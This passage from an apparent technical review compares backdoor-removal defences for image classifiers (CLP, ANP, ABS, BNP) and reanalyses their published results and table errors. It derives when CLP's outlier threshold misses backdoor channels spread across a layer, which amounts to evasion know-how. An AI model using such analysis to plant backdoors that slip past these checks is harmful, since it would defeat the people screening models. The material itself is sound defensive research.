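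CLP computes all scores from the original weights, so pruning one layer doesn't affect the scores in another, and one pass is enough. The only setting is $u$. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

Zheng and colleagues first merge batch normalisation into the convolution weights. They describe this step in the text, but the printed algorithm leaves it out, so code written from the algorithm alone would give the wrong scores for a network with batch normalisation. Normalisation cancels any rescaling of the raw weights, so their size is a poor measure of how strongly a channel reacts. A filter with a raw norm of 1.5, a batch-normalisation scale of 0.8 and a stored standard deviation of 0.6 has a merged score of $1.5 \times 0.8/0.6 = 2.0$.

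### What the reshaping leaves out

A convolution is a linear function of its whole input, so each output channel can be written as a matrix with one row for each output position and one column for each input number. With 64 input maps of 32×32 numbers, that matrix has 1,024 rows and 65,536 columns, or about 67 million entries, nearly all of them zero. The reshaped matrix has 576 entries. Zheng and colleagues use the reshaped matrix's spectral norm to approximate that of the full matrix, which would take too much time and memory to compute, and they report acceptable results.

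For a 3×3 filter, the true norm is between one and three times the score. (For an $h \times w$ filter, the upper limit is $\sqrt{hw}$ times the score.) For example, suppose two filters each read a single input map. The first has a weight of 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, and the second has nine weights of 1/3. They get the same score because both have length 1 when reshaped into a row of nine numbers. But on a uniform area of brightness 1, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs $9 \times 1/3 = 3$.

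The score is therefore not strictly an upper bound, and one channel can react three times as strongly as another with the same score. The error is largest for filters that respond to a regular pattern covering a large area.

### The link with the trigger's effect

CLP is useful only if channels with a high bound react strongly to the trigger. Researchers can measure this reaction by the trigger-activated change (TAC), the average change in a channel's output when they add the trigger. Zheng and colleagues plotted the bound against TAC for each of the 20 convolutional layers in a ResNet-18 with an all-to-one BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. They report that the two correlate strongly and that most channels with extreme TAC also have an abnormally high bound. In the plots, the bound goes up to roughly 0.6 in the first layer and roughly 30 in the last, so each layer needs its own threshold.

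The evidence for a "strong" correlation is limited, since Zheng and colleagues give no correlation coefficient and show only one network with one kind of trigger. They also don't plot a clean network. Part of the correlation would probably appear there too, because a channel with large weights reacts strongly to any change in the image, including a harmless patch.

Dunnett and colleagues object that most channels in these plots react to the trigger at least a little, and that the channels don't fall into two separate groups. They conclude that pruning may not be the best way to remove a backdoor. The lack of separate groups is the more serious problem, because if the scores form one continuous range, any threshold will either leave some backdoor channels or remove some useful ones.

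### A layer of 64 channels

Suppose a layer has 64 channels. Thirty-one have a score of 0.9, another 31 have a score of 1.1, and two backdoor channels have a score of 2.0. The mean is

$$\mu = \frac{31\times0.9 + 31\times1.1 + 2\times2.0}{64} = 1.031,$$

and the standard deviation is 0.200. With $u=3$ the threshold is $1.031 + 3\times0.200 = 1.63$, so CLP prunes both backdoor channels and no others. With $u=5$ the threshold is 2.03, and CLP prunes nothing.

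The two backdoor channels' own scores raised the threshold. Without them, the mean would be 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the threshold would be 1.5 even with $u=5$. The more high-scoring channels a layer has, the more they raise the mean and the standard deviation, and beyond a certain number they keep one another below the threshold.

Zheng and colleagues don't mention this limit, but it follows from their rule with a little algebra. Let $m$ of a layer's $K$ channels share a high score and let the other $K-m$ share a score that is lower by $d$. The mean is $dm/K$ above the low score, so the high score is $d(K-m)/K$ above the mean. The standard deviation is $d\sqrt{m(K-m)}/K$. Dividing one by the other gives the number of standard deviations between a high-scoring channel and the mean, its z-score:

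$$z = \frac{K-m}{\sqrt{m(K-m)}} = \sqrt{\frac{K-m}{m}} .$$

The gap $d$ has cancelled, so $z$ does not depend on how extreme the backdoor channels are. CLP prunes them only if $z > u$, so they must make up less than $1/(1+u^2)$ of the layer. This limit is 10% for $u=3$ and about 3.8% for $u=5$.

| High-scoring channels out of 64 | z-score | Pruned with $u=3$ | Pruned with $u=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
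| 1 | 7.94 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 5.57 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 4.51 | yes | no |
| 6 | 3.11 | yes | no |
| 7 | 2.85 | no | no |

With $u=3$, CLP removes all of the high-scoring channels if there are six, and none of them if there are seven.

This is the best case for the defender, because any variation among the ordinary channels increases the standard deviation and lowers the z-score. If the ordinary scores are split between 0.9 and 1.1 as before, six channels at 2.0 have a z-score of 2.96, and CLP misses them too.

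If the high scores differ from one another, CLP may prune the highest and leave the rest. With $u=3$, it always prunes less than a tenth of a layer's channels, because Cantelli's inequality limits the fraction of values that can lie far above the mean.

The threshold $u$ restricts pruning most in small layers. With $u=3$, CLP can't prune any channels from a layer of ten or fewer, and it can prune at most one from a layer of 16, such as the first layer of Gu and colleagues' digit network. With $u=5$, CLP can prune a channel only if the layer has at least 27.

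The defender can check for this without any data by inspecting each layer's sorted scores. A group of seven channels far above the other 57 is easy to see, even though the rule doesn't flag it. A threshold based on the median would also help, because the median hardly moves until outliers make up nearly half of the layer. Neural Cleanse uses such a threshold to pick out suspicious labels, but Zheng and colleagues used only the mean and standard deviation.

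The rule also removes channels from clean networks. Zheng and colleagues justify it as the usual cutoff for outliers in a normal distribution, in which about 0.135% of values are more than three standard deviations above the mean. ResNet-18 has 4,800 convolutional channels, so if its scores were normally distributed, CLP would prune six or seven of them with $u=3$ and about 109 with $u=2$, whether or not the network had a backdoor.

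### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for each attack, poisoning 10% of the training images by default. The BadNets patch was 3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 5×5 on Tiny ImageNet. They did not run SSBA on CIFAR-10, because it needs larger images, and did not report an all-to-all attack on Tiny ImageNet.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10: ACC before → after | CIFAR-10: ASR before → after | Tiny ImageNet: ACC before → after | Tiny ImageNet: ASR before → after |
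|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 93.86 → 93.46% | 100.00 → 1.38% | 62.99 → 62.94% | 99.89 → 0.61% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.60 → 93.69% | 93.89 → 1.06% | – | – |
| Trojan | 94.06 → 93.54% | 100.00 → 2.06% | 64.09 → 63.86% | 99.99 → 0.77% |
| Clean-label | 93.14 → 91.89% | 100.00 → 2.84% | 64.94 → 64.71% | 84.74 → 0.41% |
| Blend | 94.17 → 94.07% | 99.62 → 1.90% | 63.30 → 63.12% | 99.70 → 0.74% |
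| Input-aware | 93.87 → 92.78% | 97.91 → 9.88% | 61.40 → 59.09% | 98.28 → 8.70% |
| WaNet | 94.50 → 94.06% | 99.67 → 0.56% | 60.76 → 59.52% | 99.92 → 1.57% |
| SSBA | – | – | 66.51 → 63.49% | 99.78 → 0.42% |
| Average | 94.03 → 93.36% | 98.72 → 2.81% | 63.43 → 62.39% | 97.47 → 1.89% |

Average ASR fell to 2.81% on CIFAR-10 and 1.89% on Tiny ImageNet, and average accuracy fell by 0.67 and 1.04 points. The input-aware backdoor kept the highest ASR on both datasets, accounting for half of the total remaining ASR on CIFAR-10 and two thirds on Tiny ImageNet. Without it, the averages would be about 1.6% and 0.8%. Accuracy fell most for SSBA, by three points.

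CLP took 2.87 seconds on ResNet-18 with a desktop CPU. It never runs an image through the network, so it doesn't need a graphics card.

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, retested CLP against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, also on ResNet-18. After CLP, ASR averaged 21.41%, far higher than in the original paper, mostly because they chose different attacks. On the seven familiar ones (BadNets, Trojan, Blend, clean-label, SIG, input-aware and WaNet), ASR averaged 4.1% and accuracy fell by about 1.8 points. On three more advanced attacks that the original paper didn't include, CLP left ASR between 59% and 66%.

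CLP did less well in the retest on larger images. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet with a ResNet-34, average accuracy fell from 89.64% to 82.16%, and WaNet still succeeded on 21.56% of triggered images. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so their figures may understate what CLP can do with careful settings. Even so, the figures give reason to doubt that the one-point loss on Tiny ImageNet would carry over to other large-image networks.

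### Choosing u

Zheng and colleagues ran CLP on CIFAR-10 with $u$ from 10 down to 0 and plotted ACC and ASR. As $u$ decreased, ASR dropped to nearly zero well before ACC began to fall. They use the distance between these two points to measure how easy it is to choose $u$. For Blend, any value from 3 to 5 gave nearly the same result.

Some of the ASR curves jumped back to 100% at low values of $u$. Zheng and colleagues say that nearly all the channels are pruned when $u$ is close to 0, but by their rule CLP would remove only the channels that score above their layer's mean, which is around half if the scores are spread evenly on both sides. However, these are the channels with the strongest response, and without them the network may well give every image the same label. If that label is the target, ASR is 100% even though the backdoor no longer matters.

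They also tested BadNets on two depths each of VGG, ResNet and SENet, a variant of ResNet that learns to weight its channels. Values from 3 to 4 generally worked on all of them, and VGG and SENet tolerated a wider range than ResNet. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which didn't work on the other architectures.

The blind-spot formula implies that at $u=9$, fewer than one in 82 channels in a layer can exceed the threshold. CLP therefore can't prune anything in the first two layers of a standard VGG-16, which have 64 channels each. It can prune at most one channel in each layer of 128, three in each layer of 256 and six in each layer of 512, for a total of 47 of the network's 4,224 convolutional channels. If that is enough to remove the BadNets backdoor, the backdoor depended on very few channels with extreme scores. The same setting would be useless in a network where the backdoor was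 spread more widely.

The paper gives no rule for choosing $u$ on a new dataset, and its own default was 3 on one dataset and 5 on the other. A defender with no images can't measure the effect of any choice and can do no better than start at 3 or 4. With a few hundred clean images, they can lower $u$ until accuracy starts to drop and then go back one step. For the attacks in the plots, ASR was already low by that point. Lowering $u$ also shrinks the blind spot, because the limit rises from 10% of the layer at $u=3$ to almost 14% at $u=2.5$.

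Dunnett and colleagues ran CLP with the default settings of BackdoorBench, a public toolkit for comparing attacks and defences. They found that its accuracy loss varied much more than activation pruning's, and that CLP's median loss rose significantly on EfficientNet. A single default value of $u$ is therefore risky on an architecture that Zheng and colleagues didn't test.

### Clean-label attacks and a table that seems to be mislabelled

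The clean-label attack had the narrowest range of workable $u$. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the channels in that network had lower Lipschitz bounds than those in the others. They also varied the poisoning rate with $u=3$, and two rows of the printed table seem to be swapped. The values below are ASR after pruning.

| Rate as printed | Rate probably meant | BadNets, all-to-one | BadNets, all-to-all | Trojan | Clean-label | Blend |
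|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.38% | 1.06% | 0.92% | 2.84% | 1.90% |
| 5% | 5% | 6.42% | 0.76% | 5.56% | 5.96% | 2.34% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.76% | 0.74% | 3.32% | 10.04% | 0.83% |

Zheng and colleagues write that ASR for the clean-label attack rises as the poisoning rate falls, reaching about 10% at a rate of 1%, but their table shows the opposite. The row labelled 1% also repeats most of the figures from the main CIFAR-10 results, which used a rate of 10%. Before pruning, Blend had an ASR of 100% in the row labelled 1% and only 83.63% in the row labelled 10%, although more poison should make an attack stronger. The rows are in the same order in the preprint and the conference version, so the discrepancy remains in the published paper.

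One piece of evidence points the other way. Zheng, Tang and colleagues' second paper from the same year, *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, lists a clean-label network with 94.99% ACC and 98.83% ASR at its default rate of 10%. These figures match those for the unpruned network in the row labelled 10%. However, both papers give the same result for ANP on the clean-label attack (91.13% ACC and 11.76% ASR), although their starting networks differ. At least one paper must contain a mix-up between two networks, so the match between the unpruned figures doesn't settle the question. The retest by Li and colleagues, with a default rate of 10%, gave a clean-label ASR of 1.54%, which fits the swapped reading better.

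So the rows are probably swapped, and CLP works less well on clean-label attacks that poison few images. The other attacks show no steady trend. BadNets and Trojan had their highest remaining ASR at 5%.

### Ranking channels by stored statistics

Zheng, Tang and colleagues' second paper uses another trace of the backdoor, the mean and standard deviation that batch normalisation stores during training. If the training set contained triggered images, these statistics come from both clean and triggered inputs. Clean and triggered images produce very different outputs in a backdoor channel, so its stored statistics differ from those that clean images alone would give. In a harmless channel, the stored and clean-image statistics should be almost the same.

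The method, batch-normalisation statistics-based pruning (BNP), runs a few clean images through the network and measures each channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It then compares them with the stored values $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If both are normal, the divergence is

$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac12 .$$

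Suppose a channel's output has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and the trigger shifts the mean to 10. If 10% of the training images carry the trigger, the stored mean is 1, the stored variance is 10 and $D$ is about 0.75. At a rate of 1%, the stored mean is 0.1, the stored variance is 1.99 and $D$ is about 0.10. $D$ is therefore much smaller when the attacker poisons few images. The method also assumes that the stored statistics still come from the poisoned training data.

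BNP prunes channels whose divergence is more than $u$ standard deviations above their layer's mean, with $u=3$ for CIFAR-10 and 4 for Tiny ImageNet. CLP uses the same rule, so both methods can miss backdoored channels for the same reason.

With 500 clean images on CIFAR-10, BNP took 0.39 seconds, reduced the average ASR over seven attacks to 3.2%, and never lowered accuracy by as much as one point. Ten images were enough for BadNets, clean-label and Blend. Refool, which uses a faint reflection as its trigger, needed more, and its ASR on Tiny ImageNet was still 23.79% after pruning. Zheng and colleagues think the clean and triggered outputs are closer together for that attack.

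Dunnett and colleagues point out that the BNP paper shows the mismatch in statistics for a single filter, not the distribution over whole layers. In their tests, BNP did well against some attacks but was the weakest method they tested against Blend, which it had handled easily in the original paper.

### Ranking channels by weight magnitude

The simplest score that needs no data is a filter's weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For a 3×3 filter, the CLP score is always between a third of the weight norm and the full norm. Dunnett and colleagues cite earlier work in which weight norms were positively correlated with TAC.

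Size alone isn't a good guide, however, because networks also need large filters for ordinary images. Li and colleagues pruned each filter, measured how much the loss on clean images rose, and compared this with the filter's size. Most backdoor filters were larger than clean filters whose pruning raised the loss by the same amount. Using this difference to find backdoor filters requires clean data.

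Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning (MNP) uses 1% of the training set, or 500 images for CIFAR-10. Like RNP, it first trains the network to increase its loss on these images, but it also shrinks the weights, which weakens the clean filters faster than the backdoor ones. It then learns a mask for each filter, with a penalty for keeping large filters. A second set of masks, learned on the original network, protects the filters that clean accuracy depends on. MNP adds the two masks and prunes the 30 filters with the lowest totals.

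Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, MNP reduced average ASR from 98.83% to 4.03%. The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 2.19 points, but its starting average is wrong. The individual results average 92.94% before MNP and 92.23% after, a loss of 0.7 points.

MNP did worse when the attacker had poisoned few images. With 250 poisoned images, the ASR for BadNets was still 10.40% after pruning, and accuracy fell from 92.35% to 85.76%. In the all-to-all version, ASR fell only from 63.51% to 44.38%.

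## Choosing a method: data, cost and head-to-head results

A defender who has to choose between the three methods will first want to know what each one needs and what it gives back.

| | ABS | ANP | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images needed | At least one per label | 500 by default, tested with as few as 50 | None |
| Run time | 115 to 18,300 seconds, rising with the number of neurons | ResNet-18 with 500 images: 241.5 seconds in the ANP paper, 22.08 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card in the CLP paper | ResNet-18: 2.87 seconds on a desktop processor |
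| What it searches | Activation values of every neuron, then image patterns for the ten best candidates | Mask values for all channels, tested against harmful perturbations | Nothing, as it computes one score per channel |
| What it returns | Suspect neurons, a rebuilt trigger and its target label | A mask value for every channel and a pruned network | A score for every channel and a pruned network |
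| Settings to choose | Largest trigger size, cut-off for a verdict | Perturbation budget, trade-off coefficient, mask threshold | The threshold $u$ |
| Main assumption | One neuron can raise the target label's score on any image | A limited change to a backdoor channel causes errors on clean images | Backdoor channels score unusually high for their layer, and there are few of them |

The two run times for ANP differ by a factor of eleven for the same network and number of images. Wu and Wang ran 2,000 iterations. Zheng and colleagues' 22 seconds would cover about 180 iterations at that speed, so they probably ran fewer, used a faster graphics card, or both.

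For one network, the differences in running time hardly matter, and the main constraint is access to clean images. Running time matters when screening a large collection. For a thousand networks of this size, CLP would need about 48 minutes and ANP, at the speed reported in its paper, 67 hours. ABS would need about two weeks at the 1,270 seconds it took on a CIFAR-10 ResNet.

### Two halves of one effect

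In the simplified last layer described earlier, a backdoor channel adds $wa$ to the target label's score, where $a$ is how far the trigger moves the channel and $w$ is how strongly the score depends on the channel. For a channel deeper in the network, with output $h$ and target score $z_t$, the same product holds approximately:

$$\Delta z_t \approx \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h}\times\Delta h .$$

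ABS and ANP test the first factor by changing a channel and observing what happens to the output. CLP estimates the second factor, since its score is an upper bound on how much a channel's activation can change when its input changes.

Suppose a trigger has to add 10 to the target class's score. One channel could do this by changing its output by 10, which later layers multiply by 1, while another could change its output by 2, which later layers multiply by 5. The effect on the score is the same, but CLP is likely to flag only the first channel. CLP can therefore miss a channel whose own weights are ordinary for its layer but whose output strongly affects later layers. It can also miss strong channels when there are enough of them to raise the layer's threshold above their own scores.

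ABS can miss a channel that raises the target's score only in combination with others, because it stimulates one neuron at a time. ANP perturbs all channels together, so it is more likely to find such a group. However, ANP can miss a channel that stays far below zero on every clean image, because a 40% change can't switch it on. This doesn't affect ABS, which sets the activation directly, or CLP, which ignores the bias.

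Zheng and colleagues argue that sensitivity to the input is closer to the essence of a backdoor than sensitivity of the output. The product above doesn't support that preference, because a channel that reacts strongly to the trigger is harmless if its response has no effect on later layers. CLP would still prune such a channel.

### ANP and CLP on the same networks

Zheng and colleagues ran ANP and CLP on the same backdoored ResNet-18 networks. They gave ANP 1% of the training set as clean data (500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet). The table shows the ASR left after pruning, with the results from ANP's own paper in the first column. A dash means the paper didn't include that test.

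| Backdoor | ANP in the ANP paper, CIFAR-10 | ANP in the CLP paper, CIFAR-10 | CLP, CIFAR-10 | ANP in the CLP paper, Tiny ImageNet | CLP, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 0.45% | 5.40% | 1.38% | 3.93% | 0.61% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | – | 86.22% | 1.06% | – | – |
| Trojan | – | 8.11% | 2.06% | 10.43% | 0.77% |
| Blend | 0.46% | 5.03% | 1.90% | 0.61% | 0.74% |
| Clean-label | 3.98% | 11.76% | 2.84% | 15.69% | 0.41% |
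| SIG | 0.28% | – | – | – | – |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 0.88% | 10.61% | 9.88% | 4.67% | 8.70% |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 0.86% | – | – | – | – |
| WaNet | – | 0.51% | 0.56% | 86.98% | 1.57% |
| SSBA | – | – | – | 1.01% | 0.42% |

ANP left an average ASR of 18.23% on CIFAR-10 and 17.62% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 2.81% and 1.89% for CLP. Most of the gap comes from one attack on each dataset. ANP left an ASR of 86.22% on all-to-all BadNets on CIFAR-10, where CLP left 1.06%, and 86.98% on WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, where CLP left 1.57%. Without those two attacks, ANP's averages are 6.9% and 6.1%, and CLP's are 3.1% and 1.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, ANP did better than CLP against the input-aware backdoor, with a lower ASR and 2.3 points higher accuracy.

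Accuracy also fell in both failures, by 4.3 points on all-to-all BadNets and 5.9 on WaNet. ANP had evidently pruned channels the network needed and left those that carried the backdoor. A defender would at least have seen from the drop that something had gone wrong.

Wu and Wang tested neither of these cases. In their all-to-all test, which used the input-aware backdoor, ANP reduced the ASR to 0.86%, so an all-to-all attack doesn't by itself make ANP fail. They also didn't use Tiny ImageNet.

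The two papers' results are harder to reconcile on the four attacks they both tested (all-to-one BadNets, Blend, clean-label and all-to-one input-aware). ANP left an average ASR of 1.4% in its own paper and 8.2% in the CLP paper, while CLP left 4.0%. Which method did better therefore depends on which paper's ANP result one trusts.

Wu and Wang averaged five runs with one fixed group of settings, and their BadNets attack poisoned about 4.5% of the training images, compared with 10% in the CLP paper. Zheng and colleagues chose ANP's pruning threshold to get its best performance. On three of the four shared attacks, ANP lost less accuracy in their runs than in Wu and Wang's (0.51 points against 1.38 on Blend) and left more of the backdoor. A threshold that prunes too few channels would produce this pattern, but not the clean-label result, where ANP lost more accuracy and also left a higher ASR.

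Each team had more reason to tune its own method well than to tune the competing methods, and this applies to Wu and Wang's baselines as much as to Zheng and colleagues'.

### Three duplicated results

The CIFAR-10 table in the CLP paper also includes neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a network to match the attention maps of an already fine-tuned copy. In three of the table's seven rows (all-to-one BadNets, input-aware and WaNet), NAD and ANP have the same accuracy and ASR to two decimals. Two unrelated methods wouldn't match that closely by chance, so someone probably copied figures from one column into the other.

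The printed averages suggest that the error is in NAD's column. ANP's seven ASR values average 18.23%, as printed, but NAD's average 3.67%, not the printed 4.30%. The accuracy averages match both columns, apart from rounding, so they don't help identify the error. The Tiny ImageNet table has another error in NAD's summary. NAD's ASR values there average 45.57%, but the table lists that number as the average drop and gives the average as 62.13%.

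The duplicated figures therefore probably belong to ANP, which would put the mistakes in the NAD column. Neither of ANP's two large failures is among the duplicates. Still, three of ANP's seven CIFAR-10 results are less certain than the rest, so small differences in those rows are unreliable.

### What BackdoorBench tests

Benchmarks reduce some of these problems by testing every method under the same protocol. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a public codebase with 20 attacks and 32 defences. It isn't fully independent, since some of its authors also developed defences it includes, and Li Liu is listed as an author of both the benchmark and the CLP paper. The evaluation pairs 12 of the attacks with 16 of the defences, including ANP and CLP, on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) and at five poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%. It uses four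 architectures: PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The benchmark includes results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations.

The paper presents its results as plots and heat maps, while the individual scores are on an online leaderboard. The heat maps use the defence effectiveness rate (DER), which combines the two quantities a repair should balance:

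$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ACC}}) + 1}{2},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the drop caused by the defence, as a fraction. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. By this formula, the all-to-all BadNets results in the CLP paper give CLP a DER of 0.96 and ANP 0.52.

The most useful finding for a defender choosing between ANP and CLP is that the pruning settings of both methods had very strong effects on ASR and accuracy. Wu and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and Blend, although both original papers had described their methods as insensitive to such choices.

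The two methods also responded differently to the poisoning ratio. ANP did relatively well at all five ratios, apart from a few attacks. Against SIG, it pruned 328 neurons when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data and 466 at 10%. Triggered images stopped clustering together inside the network only at 10%, so the backdoor was easier to remove when more of the data was poisoned.

For CLP, the remaining ASR rose with the poisoning ratio in most cases. Wu and colleagues suggest that more poison involves more neurons in the backdoor, which makes it harder to prune most of them without hurting accuracy. This fits CLP's rule, which leaves high-scoring channels unpruned when there are enough of them. But ASR also rose with the ratio in undefended networks, so part of the trend may only reflect weak attacks at low ratios.

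BadNets was generally easy for defences to remove on all four datasets, while Blend was difficult. Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes. Both original papers had reported that their methods handled Blend easily.

### The 2024 survey

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 methods for removing backdoors, using the same toolkit with some additions of their own. They combined eight attacks, three datasets, four architectures and three poisoning ratios into 288 scenarios. In each scenario, they gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated every test with ten random selections, for a total of 122,236 experiments. They ran each method with one set of default settings and published the results as box plots.

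No pruning method had a better median result than Fine-Pruning, which dates from 2018, though ANP and CLP performed about as well. Fine-Pruning had performed poorly in the papers that introduced ANP and CLP, leaving an average ASR of 21% in Wu and Wang's tests and 39% on CIFAR-10 in Zheng and colleagues'. This contrast is good evidence that authors tend to underrate the methods they compare against.

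However, results varied widely around the medians. CLP had a low median ASR, but in a substantial number of cases most of the backdoor survived. Its accuracy loss had a similar median to Fine-Pruning's but varied much more. ANP's ASR also varied more than Fine-Pruning's. Still, ANP consistently outperformed RNP, a later method that first makes a network unlearn its clean task and that was designed to improve on ANP.

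Blend and SSBA were the hardest attacks to remove. Triggers that change from image to image were generally easier to deal with than fixed ones, even though they are difficult to reconstruct. Results for BadNets varied widely for most methods. Unlike BackdoorBench, Dunnett and colleagues found that the poisoning ratio made little difference, but their lowest ratio was 1%, ten times the lowest in BackdoorBench.

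The next table combines the findings on architecture from the original papers and the survey. A dash means that none of them identifies a problem or a special setting.

| Architecture | ANP | CLP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Published settings remove BadNets from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | $u$ between 3 and 4 generally works |
| VGG | Same mask thresholds as ResNet | Wider choice of $u$, with about 9 best for VGG-16 |
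| MobileNet | V2 needs half the usual perturbation budget, and V3 had a higher median ASR at the default budget | – |
| EfficientNet | – | Median accuracy loss rises sharply at $u=3$, and ASR is unstable |

Some of the variation in the survey comes from default settings. Dunnett and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.4 for ANP on every architecture, including MobileNet. They also ran CLP with $u=3$ on Tiny ImageNet, where Zheng and colleagues had used 5. Better settings would probably have improved some of these results, but a defender who can't measure ASR often has only the defaults, so the survey may be closer to real use than the original papers.

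ANP and CLP are also harder to apply to some newer architectures. Wu and colleagues note that ANP relies on batch-normalisation layers, which ConvNeXt and standard vision transformers don't have. A defender could perturb the weights and biases directly instead, but Wu and Wang didn't try this on such networks. CLP scores convolutional filters, and a standard vision transformer has only one convolutional layer, so CLP would leave nearly all of the network unexamined.

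### ABS first, pruning second

Remaining ASR can't be used to compare ABS with ANP and CLP, because ABS doesn't change the network. A high REASR means only that ABS's search for a trigger succeeded. ABS is not among BackdoorBench's 32 defences, and the 2024 survey covers only methods that remove backdoors.

Running ABS before pruning can still help. If ABS finds a small pattern that sends nearly every image to one label, the defender has a reason to prune. The defender can also use that pattern as a substitute for the real trigger, stamping it on clean images before and after pruning to measure how often it works.

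Dunnett and colleagues point out that a defender who tunes a method without triggered images can only tune it for accuracy. The stand-in partly solves this problem. Suppose it fools the original network on 95% of images, and that after CLP it still works on 90% with $u=5$, 40% with $u=4$ and 2% with $u=3$. If accuracy is almost the same at all three settings, the stand-in gives the defender a good reason to choose $u=3$ that accuracy alone would not.

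Testing a repaired network with a rebuilt trigger is better at detecting a possible failure than at confirming success. If the rebuilt trigger still works, either the repair has failed or the trigger exploits a natural feature of the target class. If it no longer works, the real trigger may still produce the target label through channels that the rebuilt one never used.

The strength of evidence a defender needs from ABS depends on how they will use it. Pruning a clean network by mistake usually lowers accuracy by about a point on the tested architectures, so a defender who only wants a safer network can act on a moderately suspicious result. Accusing a supplier requires much stronger evidence, including a check that the pattern isn't a natural feature.

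A negative result from ABS is less informative when the trigger may vary between images. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many tools for reconstructing triggers work on reusable patches but struggle with input-aware and sample-specific backdoors. CLP takes seconds, so a defender with a few labelled images to check for lost accuracy can reasonably try it even when ABS finds nothing.

### Three defenders

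**Without clean data**, CLP is the only one of the three methods that runs as published. On a ResNet or VGG network, it is reasonable to start with $u$ at 3 or 4 and inspect each layer's sorted scores. This is risky on an unfamiliar architecture, because CLP can damage the network badly and the defender has no way to notice.

Even 50 labelled images would be enough to show that pruning has badly damaged a network. A network with 94% accuracy gets about 3 of them wrong, and one that pruning has reduced to 70% gets about 15 wrong. A sample this small can't reveal a loss of one or two percentage points.

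**A few images per label.** ABS was designed for defenders with this little data and should come first, with CLP for the repair. ANP is a poor choice because its median ASR in the survey rose as the number of images per class fell. Dunnett and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that ANP stops working on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 images, though they caution against applying that figure to other datasets. Wu and Wang reported low ASR for most backdoors with 50 images, but accuracy fell by four points or more.

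Methods that retrain the weights are also risky with so little data. In the survey, they lost more accuracy than pruning methods did when the defender had fewer images. The few images available are better used for running ABS and checking the pruned network.

With about 500 images, the amount ANP was designed for, the choice between ANP and CLP is close. I would start with CLP because it doesn't use the images, so the defender can keep all 500 for testing accuracy.

 

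The defender can also use the images to tune $u$ as described for CLP. If accuracy falls before the rebuilt trigger stops working, or if CLP does badly on the architecture, ANP is the better option, run on a fresh copy of the network. ANP fits its masks to the images it receives, so the defender should hold some back for testing. With 100 held-out images, an accuracy near 94% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the test would reveal failures like the two in the CLP paper only if they are large.

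With this much data, a defender can also consider methods that retrain the network. In Wu and Wang's tests, plain fine-tuning with a high learning rate reduced average ASR to 3.0%, close to ANP's 1.2%, but lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, compared with 1.5 for ANP. Two more refined versions, FT-SAM and SAU, did best in Dunnett and colleagues' 2024 survey. FT-SAM searches for weights that stay accurate under small disturbances, and SAU trains the network to resist altered images that fool both the original and the retrained versions. Both had a low median ASR, and their results varied less than those of the other methods, though they lost more accuracy than plain fine-tuning.

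Some newer defences combine pruning with fine-tuning. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) prunes the channels that change most during a first stage of treatment, so that the later fine-tuning is less likely to reactivate the backdoor. It works on vision transformers as well as convolutional networks, so it is worth considering for networks without batch normalisation.

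## Attacks and networks on which the methods fail

ABS, ANP and CLP rely on assumptions about where the backdoor is, what the trigger does and how the network is built. When one of these assumptions is wrong, accuracy may collapse, which a defender with some labelled images will notice. In worse cases, accuracy stays high and the backdoor keeps working.

### The backdoor sits in a few prominent channels

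Pruning depends on the backdoor being concentrated in a few channels or neurons. Xu and Koffas tested 12 attacks against 17 defences, mostly on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. Some of these attacks use triggers that people can't see in the input. Others make triggered and clean images produce similar activations, so a defender who compares the activations finds no separate group.

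With both kinds of hiding, the backdoor was still concentrated in a few channels. Xu and Koffas pruned every channel whose trigger-activated change (TAC) exceeded a threshold. For each of ten attacks, they found a threshold at which the attack success rate was low and clean accuracy stayed high.

A defender without the trigger has to find the same channels with a method such as ANP or CLP. The next table shows how well these two did with their published default settings. Every attack had an ASR of at least 90% before pruning.

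| Backdoor | ACC before | ACC after ANP | ASR after ANP | ACC after CLP | ASR after CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.13% | 91.60% | 1.06% | 88.99% | 49.02% |
| Blend | 94.42% | 93.57% | 0.33% | 90.30% | 0.54% |
| WaNet | 93.60% | 91.08% | 0.49% | 91.53% | 2.12% |
| Input-aware | 92.88% | 92.84% | 0.71% | 92.24% | 0.74% |
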